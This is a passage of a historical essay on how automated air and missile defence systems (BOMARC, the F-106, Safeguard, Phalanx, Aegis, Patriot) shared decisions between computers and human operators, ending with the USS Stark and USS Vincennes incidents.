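*Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense 1944-1964*, an official history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command, describes "heady talk" in the early 1950s that missiles would eventually supplant the manned interceptor. In 1952, however, the command requested 151 squadrons of fighters as well as 3,000 BOMARC missiles. Its plans for BOMARC grew and then collapsed.

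| Date | Squadrons or bases | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of 1952 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Plan of 1953 | 53 | 5,300 |
| Plan of 1955 | 40 | 4,800 |
| Plan of June 1959 | 18 | 1,080 |
| In service at the end of 1964 | 8 | about 240 |

The programme's first setback was its cost. The estimate rose from $1.93 billion in September 1955 to $3.42 billion in August 1956, and the Air Force rejected the plan for 40 full squadrons.

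Tests in 1958 showed that a computer could guide an interceptor missile. SAGE's first attempt to steer one, in August, failed. A week later SAGE guided another to a direct hit on an old B-17 bomber flying without a crew as a target drone. In October it steered two missiles, launched 12 seconds apart, at separate drones. One scored a direct hit and the other passed within four feet, but its fuze didn't work properly.

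It was also fragile. In the first test against a supersonic target, the SAGE computer received no information about the target during the last 72 seconds of the guided approach, and the missile missed by 12,000 feet. In July 1959, two missiles rose into firing position six seconds early during a countdown. A faulty rectifier at a microwave relay station had produced noise on the line, which the launch equipment responded to as a command.

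By October 1959 the Air Force had enough BOMARC launches from its Florida test site to estimate how well the whole system worked. Boeing, the manufacturer, had predicted that 40% of the missiles in ready storage would fire and that 40% of those would intercept, for an overall success rate of 16%. The actual rate was about 10%. Air Defense Command put the cost of a BOMARC at $3.2 million and that of an F-106, the newest fighter, at $4.4 million, but a fighter that missed could land and try again. At a 10% success rate, destroying each bomber would have taken over $30 million worth of missiles.

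The results improved. By the end of testing in 1963 the Air Force had launched 215 missiles, and Air Defense Command expected all the components to work together about half the time. Low-flying targets remained a problem. In a test in June 1963 the seeker locked on to a bomber's reflection in the sea, then switched several times between the bomber and the reflection before the missile hit the water. Boeing counted this as a success because the fuze had gone off within theoretical killing distance, but the Air Force's testers thought the problem remained.

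In March 1960 the Air Force asked Congress to limit BOMARC to ten bases, two of them in Canada. Its witnesses cited the delays and test failures, and the growing Soviet force of ballistic missiles, which BOMARC could not stop. The House of Representatives voted to give BOMARC no money and to spend $215 million on more F-106s. The Senate preferred the missile, and the two chambers compromised on the ten bases.

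Canada tried most directly to replace fighters with missiles. It cancelled its new fighter, the Avro Arrow, in 1959 and accepted BOMARC, but it also bought American Voodoo fighters two years later. The missiles arrived before Canada had agreed to accept their nuclear warheads. The dispute over the warheads helped to bring down John Diefenbaker's government in 1963, and the Canadian missile squadrons were not ready for combat until early 1964. An automatic interceptor was no use until a government had authorised its warhead, and a better seeker could not have resolved that political dispute.

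Both air forces retired BOMARC in 1972. It had never been used in combat, according to *Boeing CIM-10B Super Bomarc*, an account by the Canadian museum Ingenium. Many of the missiles became target drones for other air defence weapons.

### The F-106, which kept its pilot

The Air Force bought 340 F-106s between 1959 and 1960. They worked with the same SAGE centres as BOMARC, and their equipment could do nearly as much without a person. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Convair F-106A Delta Dart*, the pilot took off and could then hand control to the MA-1, the aircraft's electronic guidance and fire control system. The MA-1 could fly the aircraft to the right height and the attack position, fire the missiles, break away and bring it back near the base, where the pilot took over to land.

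Pilots didn't have to use all of this. In the SAGE intercepts Odle described, they took over for the final attack and fired the weapon themselves.

*Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE*, a technical page about the F-106, says that the pilot was needed only for takeoff, landing or a malfunction. The word "only" is misleading, given how often BOMARC malfunctioned. If an F-106's automatic system failed, the pilot could continue the attack by hand or at least bring the aircraft home, whereas a BOMARC with the same fault was lost. The two had different engines and airframes, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives a practical reason for keeping a pilot, separate from any moral one.

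A pilot also made the F-106 useful short of war, because the pilot could fly up to an unknown aircraft, see what it was, and turn back. The F-106 remained the mainstay of American air defence until 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and it outlasted BOMARC by 16 years.

### Licklider's interim

Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) appeared the same month the Air Force asked Congress to cut BOMARC. Licklider expected machines to eventually surpass the human brain in most of its functions, and asked what people and computers could do together in the meantime.

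Licklider took the date in his forecast from an Air Force study group, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. He allowed five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, but he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He forecast the order of events with some confidence but put almost no limit on how long the partnership would last.

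Licklider's argument reflects his work on SAGE. History News Network's *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also traces the idea of symbiosis partly to experience with SAGE's computers. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer that took one prepared job at a time. The commander would state the problem one day, see a programmer the next, and receive 20 feet of paper covered in numbers the following week, long after the battle was over. By contrast, he cited SAGE as a system that already suggested courses of action to its operators.

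Licklider did not think much of the jobs that such systems gave people. In some large control systems, he wrote, the operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because they had been meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short. SAGE stood for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. In a real partnership, the person would set goals, ask questions and judge the computer's suggestions, while the computer did the calculating and searching. By that standard, a pilot who sat in an F-106 in case something broke was not the computer's partner.

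Licklider did give one reason for keeping even that kind of operator. People can handle situations so unlikely that nobody has written a program for them, and there are many such situations. If there are 1,000 of them, each independent and with a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising in a given engagement, the chance that at least one arises is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. This argument holds only if the operator notices the odd case and has time to deal with it.

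He also described the kind of work that needs no partnership. If people can think a problem through in advance, they can write the program and leave the computer to run it. This description was a better guide to the next 15 years than the date of 1980.

### Safeguard

Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. The Army built it in North Dakota to protect nuclear missile silos, and it went into service in 1975. It had two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan was meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and Sprint was meant to destroy any remaining warheads in their last seconds of flight.

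The time available follows from the formula for the interval between detection and launch, (*D* − *K*)/*v* − *K*/*u*. The values here are round numbers for illustration. A long-range missile's warhead arrives at about 7 km per second. If radar detects it 3,000 km away and a Spartan averaging 3 km per second is to meet it at 500 km, the defenders have

(3,000 − 500)/7 − 500/3 ≈ 190 seconds.

Sprint had to wait, because lightweight decoys fly just like warheads until the air begins to slow them down. Suppose that the computer can pick out the real warhead at 150 km and that a Sprint, also averaging 3 km per second, is to meet it at 30 km. That leaves

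(150 − 30)/7 − 30/3 ≈ 7 seconds,

and the attack might include dozens of warheads. No crew could have approved those shots one by one.

The human decision therefore came at the start. Hawley calls Safeguard "near-autonomous" because the computer fought the battle once it had permission to begin engaging. The authority to use nuclear weapons belonged to the President, who could delegate it in advance, as Eisenhower had done for air defence in 1956. Either way, the human decision was whether to start firing, and the program then chose the targets.

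Hawley thinks this arrangement was reasonable for a system meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the tolerance for risk is very high. The firing rule from the start of this history, to fire when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*), supports the same conclusion. There are no airliners above the atmosphere, so once a nuclear attack is known to be under way, the loss *F* from shooting at the wrong object is small compared with the loss *L* from letting a warhead through. The computer should then fire on quite weak evidence. Before anyone knows that there is an attack, *F* is much larger, because setting off nuclear weapons by mistake could itself start a war. The person who gave the release decided whether an attack was under way, and that one decision covered every target.

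People could also largely think through Safeguard's battle beforehand, because warheads follow predictable paths. This was Licklider's condition for leaving a problem to a computer. Aircraft are not predictable in this way, and Hawley considers this level of automation unsuitable for Patriot, which later inherited Safeguard's engagement logic but operates in more crowded and ambiguous airspace.

The weak point was the computer program, which had more than two million instructions and had to work the first time it was used against a real attack. The Army fired Spartans and Sprints at real test warheads over the Pacific, with some success. But it could not stage an attack by a large Soviet force, and the test ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Such explosions can blind radar for a time, so the tests left out a condition that the defenders' own weapons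 would have created.

Licklider was among the critics. In a 1969 essay for Abram Chayes and Jerome Wiesner's book on the proposed missile defence, he pointed out that earlier large software projects had repeatedly taken longer and worked less well than their planners expected. Programs of that size become dependable through use and correction, but a missile defence could not be tried out in a real war before it was needed. Engineers could find many errors by simulating attacks, but a simulation tests only the situations its designers thought to include.

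Adding an operator would not have answered this objection. A person cannot diagnose a fault in two million instructions in seven seconds. In 1960 Licklider had wanted people to handle unlikely events, but here those events would have come too fast for them. An operator might have helped most by stopping the system from firing when there was no attack, but that would not have made the defence work.

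Safeguard hardly ran long enough to show who was right. A 1972 treaty, tightened in 1974, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one site each with 100 interceptors, and a Soviet attack with multiple-warhead missiles could have overwhelmed that number. The House voted to close the site in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational, and the Army shut it down in February 1976. The long-range radar stayed in service to give warning of an attack. Safeguard was the most automated air or missile defence the country had built, but Congress closed it because of its cost and limited usefulness, not because a computer would have run the battle.

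### The defence of Moscow

The Soviet Union used its treaty allowance to defend Moscow and kept the system in service. In the 1970s this was the A-35, with 64 nuclear-armed interceptors designed to destroy warheads above the atmosphere. It had no short-range interceptor like Sprint, so its crews and computers had to act within minutes but did not have to fight a final engagement in seconds. Its successor, the A-135, added short-range interceptors and entered service in the 1990s.

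Soviet designers had the same reason to automate as the Americans, since a warhead gives both sides the same few minutes to respond. Open accounts of the Moscow system describe its radars and missiles much more fully than its chain of command, and they don't establish how much an officer could change once an engagement had begun. The system's survival shows that a government was willing to keep a nuclear-armed missile defence beside its capital for half a century, but it is poor evidence about whether the people at the consoles improved that defence.

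## 1970s and 1980s: Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot get an automatic mode

On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said and killed 47 of its crew. The boats, which displaced less than 100 tons each, fired Soviet Styx missiles from inside the harbour, about 25 km away. A Styx flew at roughly 0.3 km per second, so the first one arrived in under a minute and a half. The *Eilat* dated from 1944 and had only guns to defend itself against missiles.

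Like Safeguard's operators, ships' crews now had too many decisions to make in too little time. But ships shared the sky with airliners and friendly aircraft, while Safeguard worked at the edge of space. Between 1980 and 1984, US forces put into service three weapons that could fire without anyone approving the shot: the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system for cruisers and the Army's Patriot missile.

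### Why a crew was too slow

After the Second World War, warships carried separate sensors and weapons, and the crew coordinated them by hand. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) dates the end of this arrangement to the arrival of radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons. Only a computer could do the continuous calculations that kept the radar and the missile working together. This was a reason to let computers steer missiles, but it did not settle whether a person or a computer should decide to fire them.

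Reaction time was also the reason for automating that decision. In the earlier example, a subsonic sea-skimming missile left about 70 seconds between detection and the last useful moment to launch. If five people in turn notice the missile, report it, judge it, give the order and aim, and each takes eight seconds, they use 40 of those seconds. A supersonic missile left only 24 seconds, so the same crew would run out of time before finishing. The delay came from passing the problem from one person to the next, so faster guns would not have solved it.

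The demand for automation predated the sinking of the *Eilat* in 1967, since the US Navy had wanted faster reactions for years. *AEGIS* (Flanagan and Luke, 1981) puts fast reaction time first among the system's five design aims and traces all five to the 1959 requirements for Typhon, an earlier weapon system. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes the sinking as adding to an existing worry about fast, low-flying missiles. Until then, designers had mostly had aircraft in mind.

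### Phalanx

Phalanx has a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a single mount. The U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the jobs that Phalanx does by itself but that separate systems had usually done, from searching for targets and judging the threat to checking whether the target was destroyed and ceasing fire. The Navy tested Phalanx aboard USS *Bigelow* in 1977 and first deployed it on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980.

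In automatic mode, the search radar picks up a missile at about 10 miles, and the computer starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. The second radar locks on at 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and keeps firing until the target is destroyed or is no longer a threat, then turns to the next target or stops firing. If these are nautical miles, a subsonic missile is about 62 seconds away at first detection, 31 at lock-on and 12 when the gun opens fire. For a supersonic missile at 0.8 km per second, the figures are 23, 12 and 5 seconds.

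Phalanx also measures where its own bullets go. The M-9 director of 1944 calculated an aiming point but could not check whether the shells reached it. Phalanx's radar follows the stream of bullets as well as the target, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim, a method called closed-loop spotting. Let *t* be the direction in which the bullets need to go, *a* the direction of the computer's aim and *b* an unknown error, perhaps from wind or a slightly misaligned mount. The bullets actually travel in the direction *a* + *b*, so the radar measures a miss of

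*m* = *a* + *b* − *t*.

The computer subtracts *m* from its aim, so the next bullets go in the direction (*a* − *m*) + *b* = *t*, straight at the target.

The Phalanx computer can correct an aiming error without identifying its cause, as long as the error stays constant. A missile seen head-on is only about half a metre across, so an error of two thousandths of a radian, which puts the bullets 3 metres wide at 1.5 km, is enough to miss. The original gun fired 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, which gave the radar a steady stream to measure. The correction still lags by the second or two that the bullets take to arrive, and it can't remove the random scatter of individual rounds. But no gunner could have watched the bullets and corrected the aim this precisely in the few seconds available.

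#### What Phalanx will shoot at

Phalanx judges an object by its motion and does not send an IFF query. Its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it is on course to hit the ship. An object at distance *r*, flying at an angle *θ* from the direct line to the ship, will pass the ship at a distance of *r* sin *θ* if it keeps straight on. An aircraft 8 km away will therefore pass 2 km from the ship if it is heading 15 degrees off that line, and within 280 metres if it is heading 2 degrees off.

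The designers had replaced the test of whose aircraft it was with a test of whether it was about to hit the ship, which radar can detect much more reliably. This was sensible for the last few seconds of a missile attack, because few friendly pilots have any reason to fly straight at a warship at high speed and low height, and letting a missile through means losing a ship. Under the firing rule set out earlier, the crew should then fire even if the probability that the object is hostile is fairly small. However, the test gives no protection to a friendly aircraft that happens to fly like a missile.

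Phalanx has two main settings. In automatic mode, it fires by itself and the operator can override it. In manual mode, the computer picks out the threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and a person fires the gun. Watts and Bode report that crews use the automatic setting when they expect to have no time to deliberate. Because that leaves so little time to override the gun, the decision about when to switch automatic mode on is more useful. A captain can leave it off in a busy harbour approach and turn it on when an attack seems likely.

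Requiring a person to approve each shot in manual mode did not always stop Phalanx from firing at the wrong object. During an exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* locked on to an American A-6 instead of the target the aircraft was towing, and shot the aircraft down. Its crew survived. The review board, quoted by Watts and Bode, found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

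In 1999 the Navy introduced Phalanx Block 1B, which could also fire at helicopters and small, fast boats. It had a camera and control stations so that operators could identify a target before firing, and early models needed a person to point the gun at small surface targets. Phalanx had been firing automatically for almost 20 years, but the designers gave people more to do because the new targets were slower and more ambiguous. For example, a speedboat's movement alone doesn't show whether it is carrying an attacker or a fisherman.

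### The same answer in other navies

The Soviet Union began developing its own rapid-fire naval gun, the AK-630M, in 1963, four years before Soviet-made missiles sank the *Eilat*. The gun entered service in 1979. One radar could direct two guns, which an operator supervised from a command post. Watts and Bode collected accounts that describe the gun as "completely automatic", but crews could also direct it through optical sights if the equipment was damaged or the target was on shore.

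Britain's Sea Wolf missile became operational in 1979. Once the crew had activated it, the ship's computers assigned and engaged targets automatically, and an officer called the missile director could overrule a launch. The Dutch navy tested a prototype of its Goalkeeper gun that same year. Goalkeeper's published reaction time is five to six seconds, about as long as one person in the imagined crew took to pass on a message.

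Four countries on both sides of the Cold War built ship weapons that could fire automatically within about two years of each other. They had different military traditions and political systems, which suggests that the speed of the missiles mattered more than any one navy's attitude to computers. How crews used these weapons is less certain. Much of the catalogue's information comes from manufacturers and defence websites, and Watts and Bode warn that it can be vague or contradictory and that the rules of engagement are often unknown. Manufacturers use "automatic" to describe what a weapon can do, but its crew may have had orders to use it differently.

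### Aegis

Phalanx protects one ship at very short range, while Aegis has to defend a group of ships around an aircraft carrier, at distances where many of the aircraft in view are friendly. The Navy awarded the Aegis development contract to the electronics company RCA in December 1969.

Aegis depends on a radar called SPY-1. Its four flat antennas face in different directions and never turn, because electronics steer the beam. A conventional antenna that turns once every six seconds would miss almost 5 km of a supersonic missile's flight between looks. SPY-1 can check a suspicious echo again almost at once. It detects targets and starts tracks automatically, and can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*.

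Aegis computers also choose weapons and guide them. The ship sends each missile course corrections for most of its flight, and a separate radar, called an illuminator, has to light up the target only near the end. The first Aegis cruisers had four illuminators. If each target needs one for ten seconds, a computer that schedules them well can handle up to 24 targets a minute, but it has to work out the timing of every interception before the missiles arrive, which no officer could do by hand.

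On 16 May 1974 a test version of Aegis aboard USS *Norton Sound* automatically detected, tracked and engaged two target drones over the Pacific, intercepting both and hitting the second directly. By 1981 the ship had engaged more than 50 targets. Flanagan and Luke, writing in the journal of a laboratory that helped to develop Aegis, report that it stopped even the most difficult targets the testers could send. The trials gave strong evidence that detection, tracking and guidance worked, but little evidence of how Aegis would tell an attacker from an airliner, because the testers had sent every drone. The first Aegis cruiser, *Ticonderoga*, entered service in 1983.

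#### Rules written in advance

Aegis could carry out an engagement from detection to interception without an operator, but its crew could specify in detail when it should do so. The ship's command entered these rules, called doctrine statements, into the computers beforehand. *Fire Control Systems*, part of a US Navy training manual, explains that the statements define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

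A statement might order the system to engage any track that is within 20 nautical miles, below 500 feet, faster than 500 knots and closing on the ship, and that has not answered an IFF query. These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret. An airliner at 30,000 feet would fail the height condition, so Aegis would not engage it. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, returning low and fast, would meet every condition.

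In the Navy's previous command system, one computer held the air picture and did some simple analysis. Aegis added a second computer that applied the ship's doctrine to that picture, according to Defense Media Network. The doctrine's rules could also cover routine matters, such as filtering out slow-flying seabirds so that they did not swamp the tracking. A third computer fed simulated situations into the other two for training, so a crew could see how its rules handled a raid before a real one came.

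Aegis crews can choose among several degrees of automation. In manual operation, a person orders each engagement. In the intermediate settings, the computer does progressively more of the preparation, such as matching a missile to the target, but a person still has to act before anything fires. In the highest setting, Auto-Special, the system fires at any target that meets the conditions of an active doctrine statement unless someone stops it. The crew can also turn a switch that blocks all firing. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat system manuals, treats manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation as standard categories and describes doctrine as something people insert to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

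Someone writing a doctrine statement makes much the same judgement as someone approving a shot, but makes it earlier and for a whole class of targets. The writer has hours to think, and several people can check the result, but the writer has to imagine the target instead of looking at it. Licklider had argued that people could leave a problem to a computer if they could think it through in advance. A doctrine statement applies this idea to one narrow kind of target at a time. Sea-skimming missiles in open ocean meet his condition fairly well, but unidentified aircraft near a civilian air route do not, so a ship that sails from one situation into the other needs new rules.

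Bode and Watts would not accept this as a full substitute for control at the moment of firing. Across the 28 air defence systems in their catalogue, they find that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and they argue that human control matters most when a weapon is used on a specific target. Their objection is strongest when the situation has changed since the crew wrote the rule. It is weaker when a supersonic missile is ten seconds away, because an operator asked to press the button would have no time to consider the decision.

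### Patriot's two modes

The US Army reached automatic fire by a different route. Its earlier command systems, Missile Mentor and Missile Minder, were separate from the weapons. They sent information and orders to missile batteries over data links, and Missile Minder could also recommend which battery should fire at which aircraft. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how Patriot moved some of this decision-making into the weapon itself. This let each battery handle more targets and respond faster.

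A Patriot battery has a radar with an electronically steered beam, several launchers and a control station where the operators sit. The computer tracks and classifies objects, ranks them as threats and works out when to launch. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch (in the loop), while in automatic mode the computer launches unless the operator stops it (on the loop).

Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it ignores the operator entirely. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5, where the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode is at level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion. Hawley considers the step between these adjacent levels a sharp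 break. Semi-automatic Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it, whereas switching to automatic meant handing the engagement over to the computer.

The table compares the main settings of the three systems.

| Step | Phalanx, automatic | Aegis, automatic under doctrine | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |
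| Identify | No IFF query; computer tests movement | Computer or crew | Computer proposes, operator can check | Computer, operator can check if there is time |
| Judge threat and assign weapon | Computer | Computer, using the crew's rules | Computer recommends | Computer |
| Authorise | Crew, by switching the mode on | Crew, by activating a rule | Operator, for each engagement | Crew, by switching the mode on |
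| Fire and guide | Computer | Computer | Computer, once approved | Computer |
| What a person can stop | Firing, by override | Firing, by veto or by blocking all launches | The launch, or the missile in flight | The launch, or the missile in flight |

The Soviet S-300 was the nearest counterpart to Patriot. It entered service at the end of the 1970s, also used a radar with an electronically steered beam, and could engage up to six targets at once, which required a computer to do much of the tracking and guidance. There is little reliable public evidence about Soviet crews' procedures in those years, including whether they had to approve each launch. The AK-630M, which had a much simpler job, is the better-documented Soviet example of automatic fire.

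#### Logic from another war

Hawley, a former air defence officer, joined the Patriot programme in the late 1970s. The automatic mode was so unlike the rest of the system that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its rules for controlling engagements had come from. The engineer said they had been adapted from Safeguard. This account rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, but Patriot's automatic mode did work much as Safeguard had.

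Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode was close to all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", or places where an operator could influence the computer's decisions during an engagement. An operator who thought one track looked wrong might have little choice but to stop the engagement or let it run. Aegis crews could narrow the conditions for automatic fire beforehand. Patriot crews had fewer ways to adjust the automation, so they depended more on noticing a mistake in time.

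The risk of mistaking friendly aircraft for enemies had mattered less for Safeguard. A program that wrongly classifies one friendly aircraft in 500 as an enemy would never make that error above the atmosphere, where there are no aircraft. Beside a busy NATO air base with 500 friendly flights a day, the same program would make it about once a day.

### The order to leave it off

Some people in the Army thought automatic should be Patriot's preferred mode, because a large Soviet raid on West Germany might have brought more aircraft than operators could approve one at a time. An operator who takes ten seconds over each target can approve only six a minute, and some aircraft would get past before the operator reached them. Hawley accepts this part of the argument, and thinks people can do harm in a saturation attack by trusting the automation too little and holding it back.

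Hawley took part in a series of studies for the Army between the late 1970s and Patriot's introduction in January 1984. The early work supported keeping people involved in decisions about ordinary air attacks, because the computer's rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and aircraft near a battlefield produce many of those. People would have to deal with the unclear cases, if they had the time and skill. The guidance issued with Patriot in 1984 was therefore not to use automatic mode.

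The Army still left the mode in the system. According to Hawley, it was available from Safeguard, and commanders could imagine Cold War situations in which they might want it. In a nuclear war, for instance, they might accept losses of friendly aircraft that would otherwise be intolerable.

By 1984, engineers had shown that Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot could all fire by themselves, and the services had set limits on when they should. Phalanx was limited mostly by its short range and its tests of a target's speed and direction. Aegis crews set their system's limits through doctrine and could change them for each patrol. Patriot's main limit was an instruction that nothing in the equipment enforced. An operator could still turn the switch, and the Army could change the instruction without altering the computer's rules.

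The original Patriot defended against aircraft, and semi-automatic mode was usually fast enough for that. From 1988 the Army upgraded it to shoot at short-range ballistic missiles as well, which required more automation than semi-automatic mode provided.

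## 1987 to 1991: the first combat tests of operators and automatic modes

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The *Stark* carried a Phalanx gun, built to stop such missiles, but the gun did not fire.

Iraq was at war with Iran, and its pilots were attacking ships that carried Iranian trade. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* counts 330 such missions in the previous nine months. None had hit an American warship, and Iraqi jets flew over US ships every day.

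### USS *Stark*

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry. The U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with its opinions blacked out but most of the timeline intact.

At 20:15 Captain Glenn Brindel stopped in the combat information centre, where the crew controls the ship's sensors and weapons. He told the officer in charge, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to closely watch an Iraqi aircraft flying south. At about 20:50 the Phalanx operator left for the toilet without telling Moncrief. The ship's own radar picked up the jet at 20:58, about 70 nautical miles away, just after Brindel had gone to his cabin.

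At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four miles. A minute later the operator asked to radio a warning, and Moncrief said to wait. The ship's second in command came in at 21:04 to discuss paperwork and waited by the chart table until Moncrief was free. At 21:05 the jet, 32.5 miles away, turned straight towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed.

The pilot fired the first missile at 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and took it for a ship. Moncrief now noticed the turn and sent for the captain, but nobody could find him. An officer went to take over the weapons console and had to ask the second in command to get out of the chair. The first radio warning went out at 21:08, at about the time the pilot fired again. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to Moncrief. The first missile hit at 21:09. The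 second hit 25 seconds later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

The radar had tracked the jet continuously for the last eight minutes. The crew expected it to fly past, as the others had. Moncrief, the captain and the second in command all had the authority to prepare the ship's weapons, and none of them did so in time.

Sharp found that the Phalanx was on standby during the whole attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Moncrief put it on standby only at 21:08, but in both accounts nobody switched it to automatic. It might have failed even in automatic, because the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. The gun had also been failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March. *Time* reported that a congressional committee concluded the *Stark*'s crew could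 not have ruled out a hit but could have made one less likely.

Brindel explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. This fear was reasonable because Phalanx selects targets only by their movement. But manual mode protects a ship only if an alert operator is at the console, and Mackworth's experiments had found that people become less alert during long, quiet watches. One operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because it sounded too often.

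A crew could do better without automatic fire. Three days earlier, an Iraqi jet had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS *Coontz*. The destroyer's crew radioed for identification, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. They were ready for an attack, but the pilot never turned towards the ship.

Brindel and Moncrief received reprimands and left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Commanders also revised the rules of engagement to stress that a captain did not have to wait for a first attack, although the old rules had already said that the Navy did not intend to absorb one.

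### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, another American crew in the Gulf made the opposite mistake. The Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the engagement from the ship's data tapes. The times below are GMT.

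At 06:43 the *Vincennes* and another ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats. At 06:47 the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters also used the airfield. The cruiser's radar detected the Airbus at once, 47 miles away and heading towards the ship. An operator checked the airline timetable. At 06:49 the crew began sending radio warnings but never received an answer. The airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not monitoring the distress frequency.

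At about 06:50 an operator saw an IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the officers turned the cruiser hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which knocked books and loose equipment off the desks. When one officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

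Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but held off. At about 15 miles the officer who coordinated tactical information, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers ordered the launch at 06:54, less than four minutes after he learned of the possible threat, when the Airbus was about ten miles away.

| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported or remembered |
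|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF reply | Only a mode that airliners also use | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Position | Inside its air corridor, 3.4 miles from the centre line | Turning off its route to attack |

Fogarty traced the false IFF reply to the area the equipment searched for replies, which did not move with the airliner's track after the operator selected it. The search area stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the reply. Unusual layers of air over the Gulf would have carried the signal further than normal.

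The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height, which appeared only as a number on smaller displays at each console. The information officer may have misread the number, or others may have mistaken spoken ranges for heights. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. One operator remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which matched that of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

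The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the aircraft's height on the display in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. Rogers also asked his commander in Bahrain for approval and got it, but the commander had no usable live data link and relied on reports from the *Vincennes*, so his approval was not an independent check. Operators on the frigate USS *Sides*, eighteen miles away, had read the correct height and judged the aircraft to be a regular passenger flight, but their assessment apparently did not get beyond their own ship.

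Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would probably have fired without them, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, closing and silent. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. The order of events gives Crist's view some support, because Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, when he already believed the aircraft was an F-14. However, he had much less time left once it was ten miles away.

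The crew's experience made a fighter seem more likely too. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Fogarty also listed the thought of the *Stark* among the pressures on Rogers. In terms of the firing rule, the crew's estimate of *p* was too high, and the *Stark* was a vivid reminder of *L*, the loss from letting an attacker through.

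Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computer, he might not have fired. This is some evidence that the machine alone would have done better, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. In automatic mode, Aegis would have followed whatever rule the crew had entered. It would have shot down the Airbus if the rule covered any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, but not if it covered only low, fast missiles.

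The human errors continued after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first told the public, wrongly, that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty recommended that the Navy show height on the large screens, make the IFF equipment follow the selected track and include simulated airliners in training. He also asked for a study of stress on crews like this one.

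### Experiments on crews under stress

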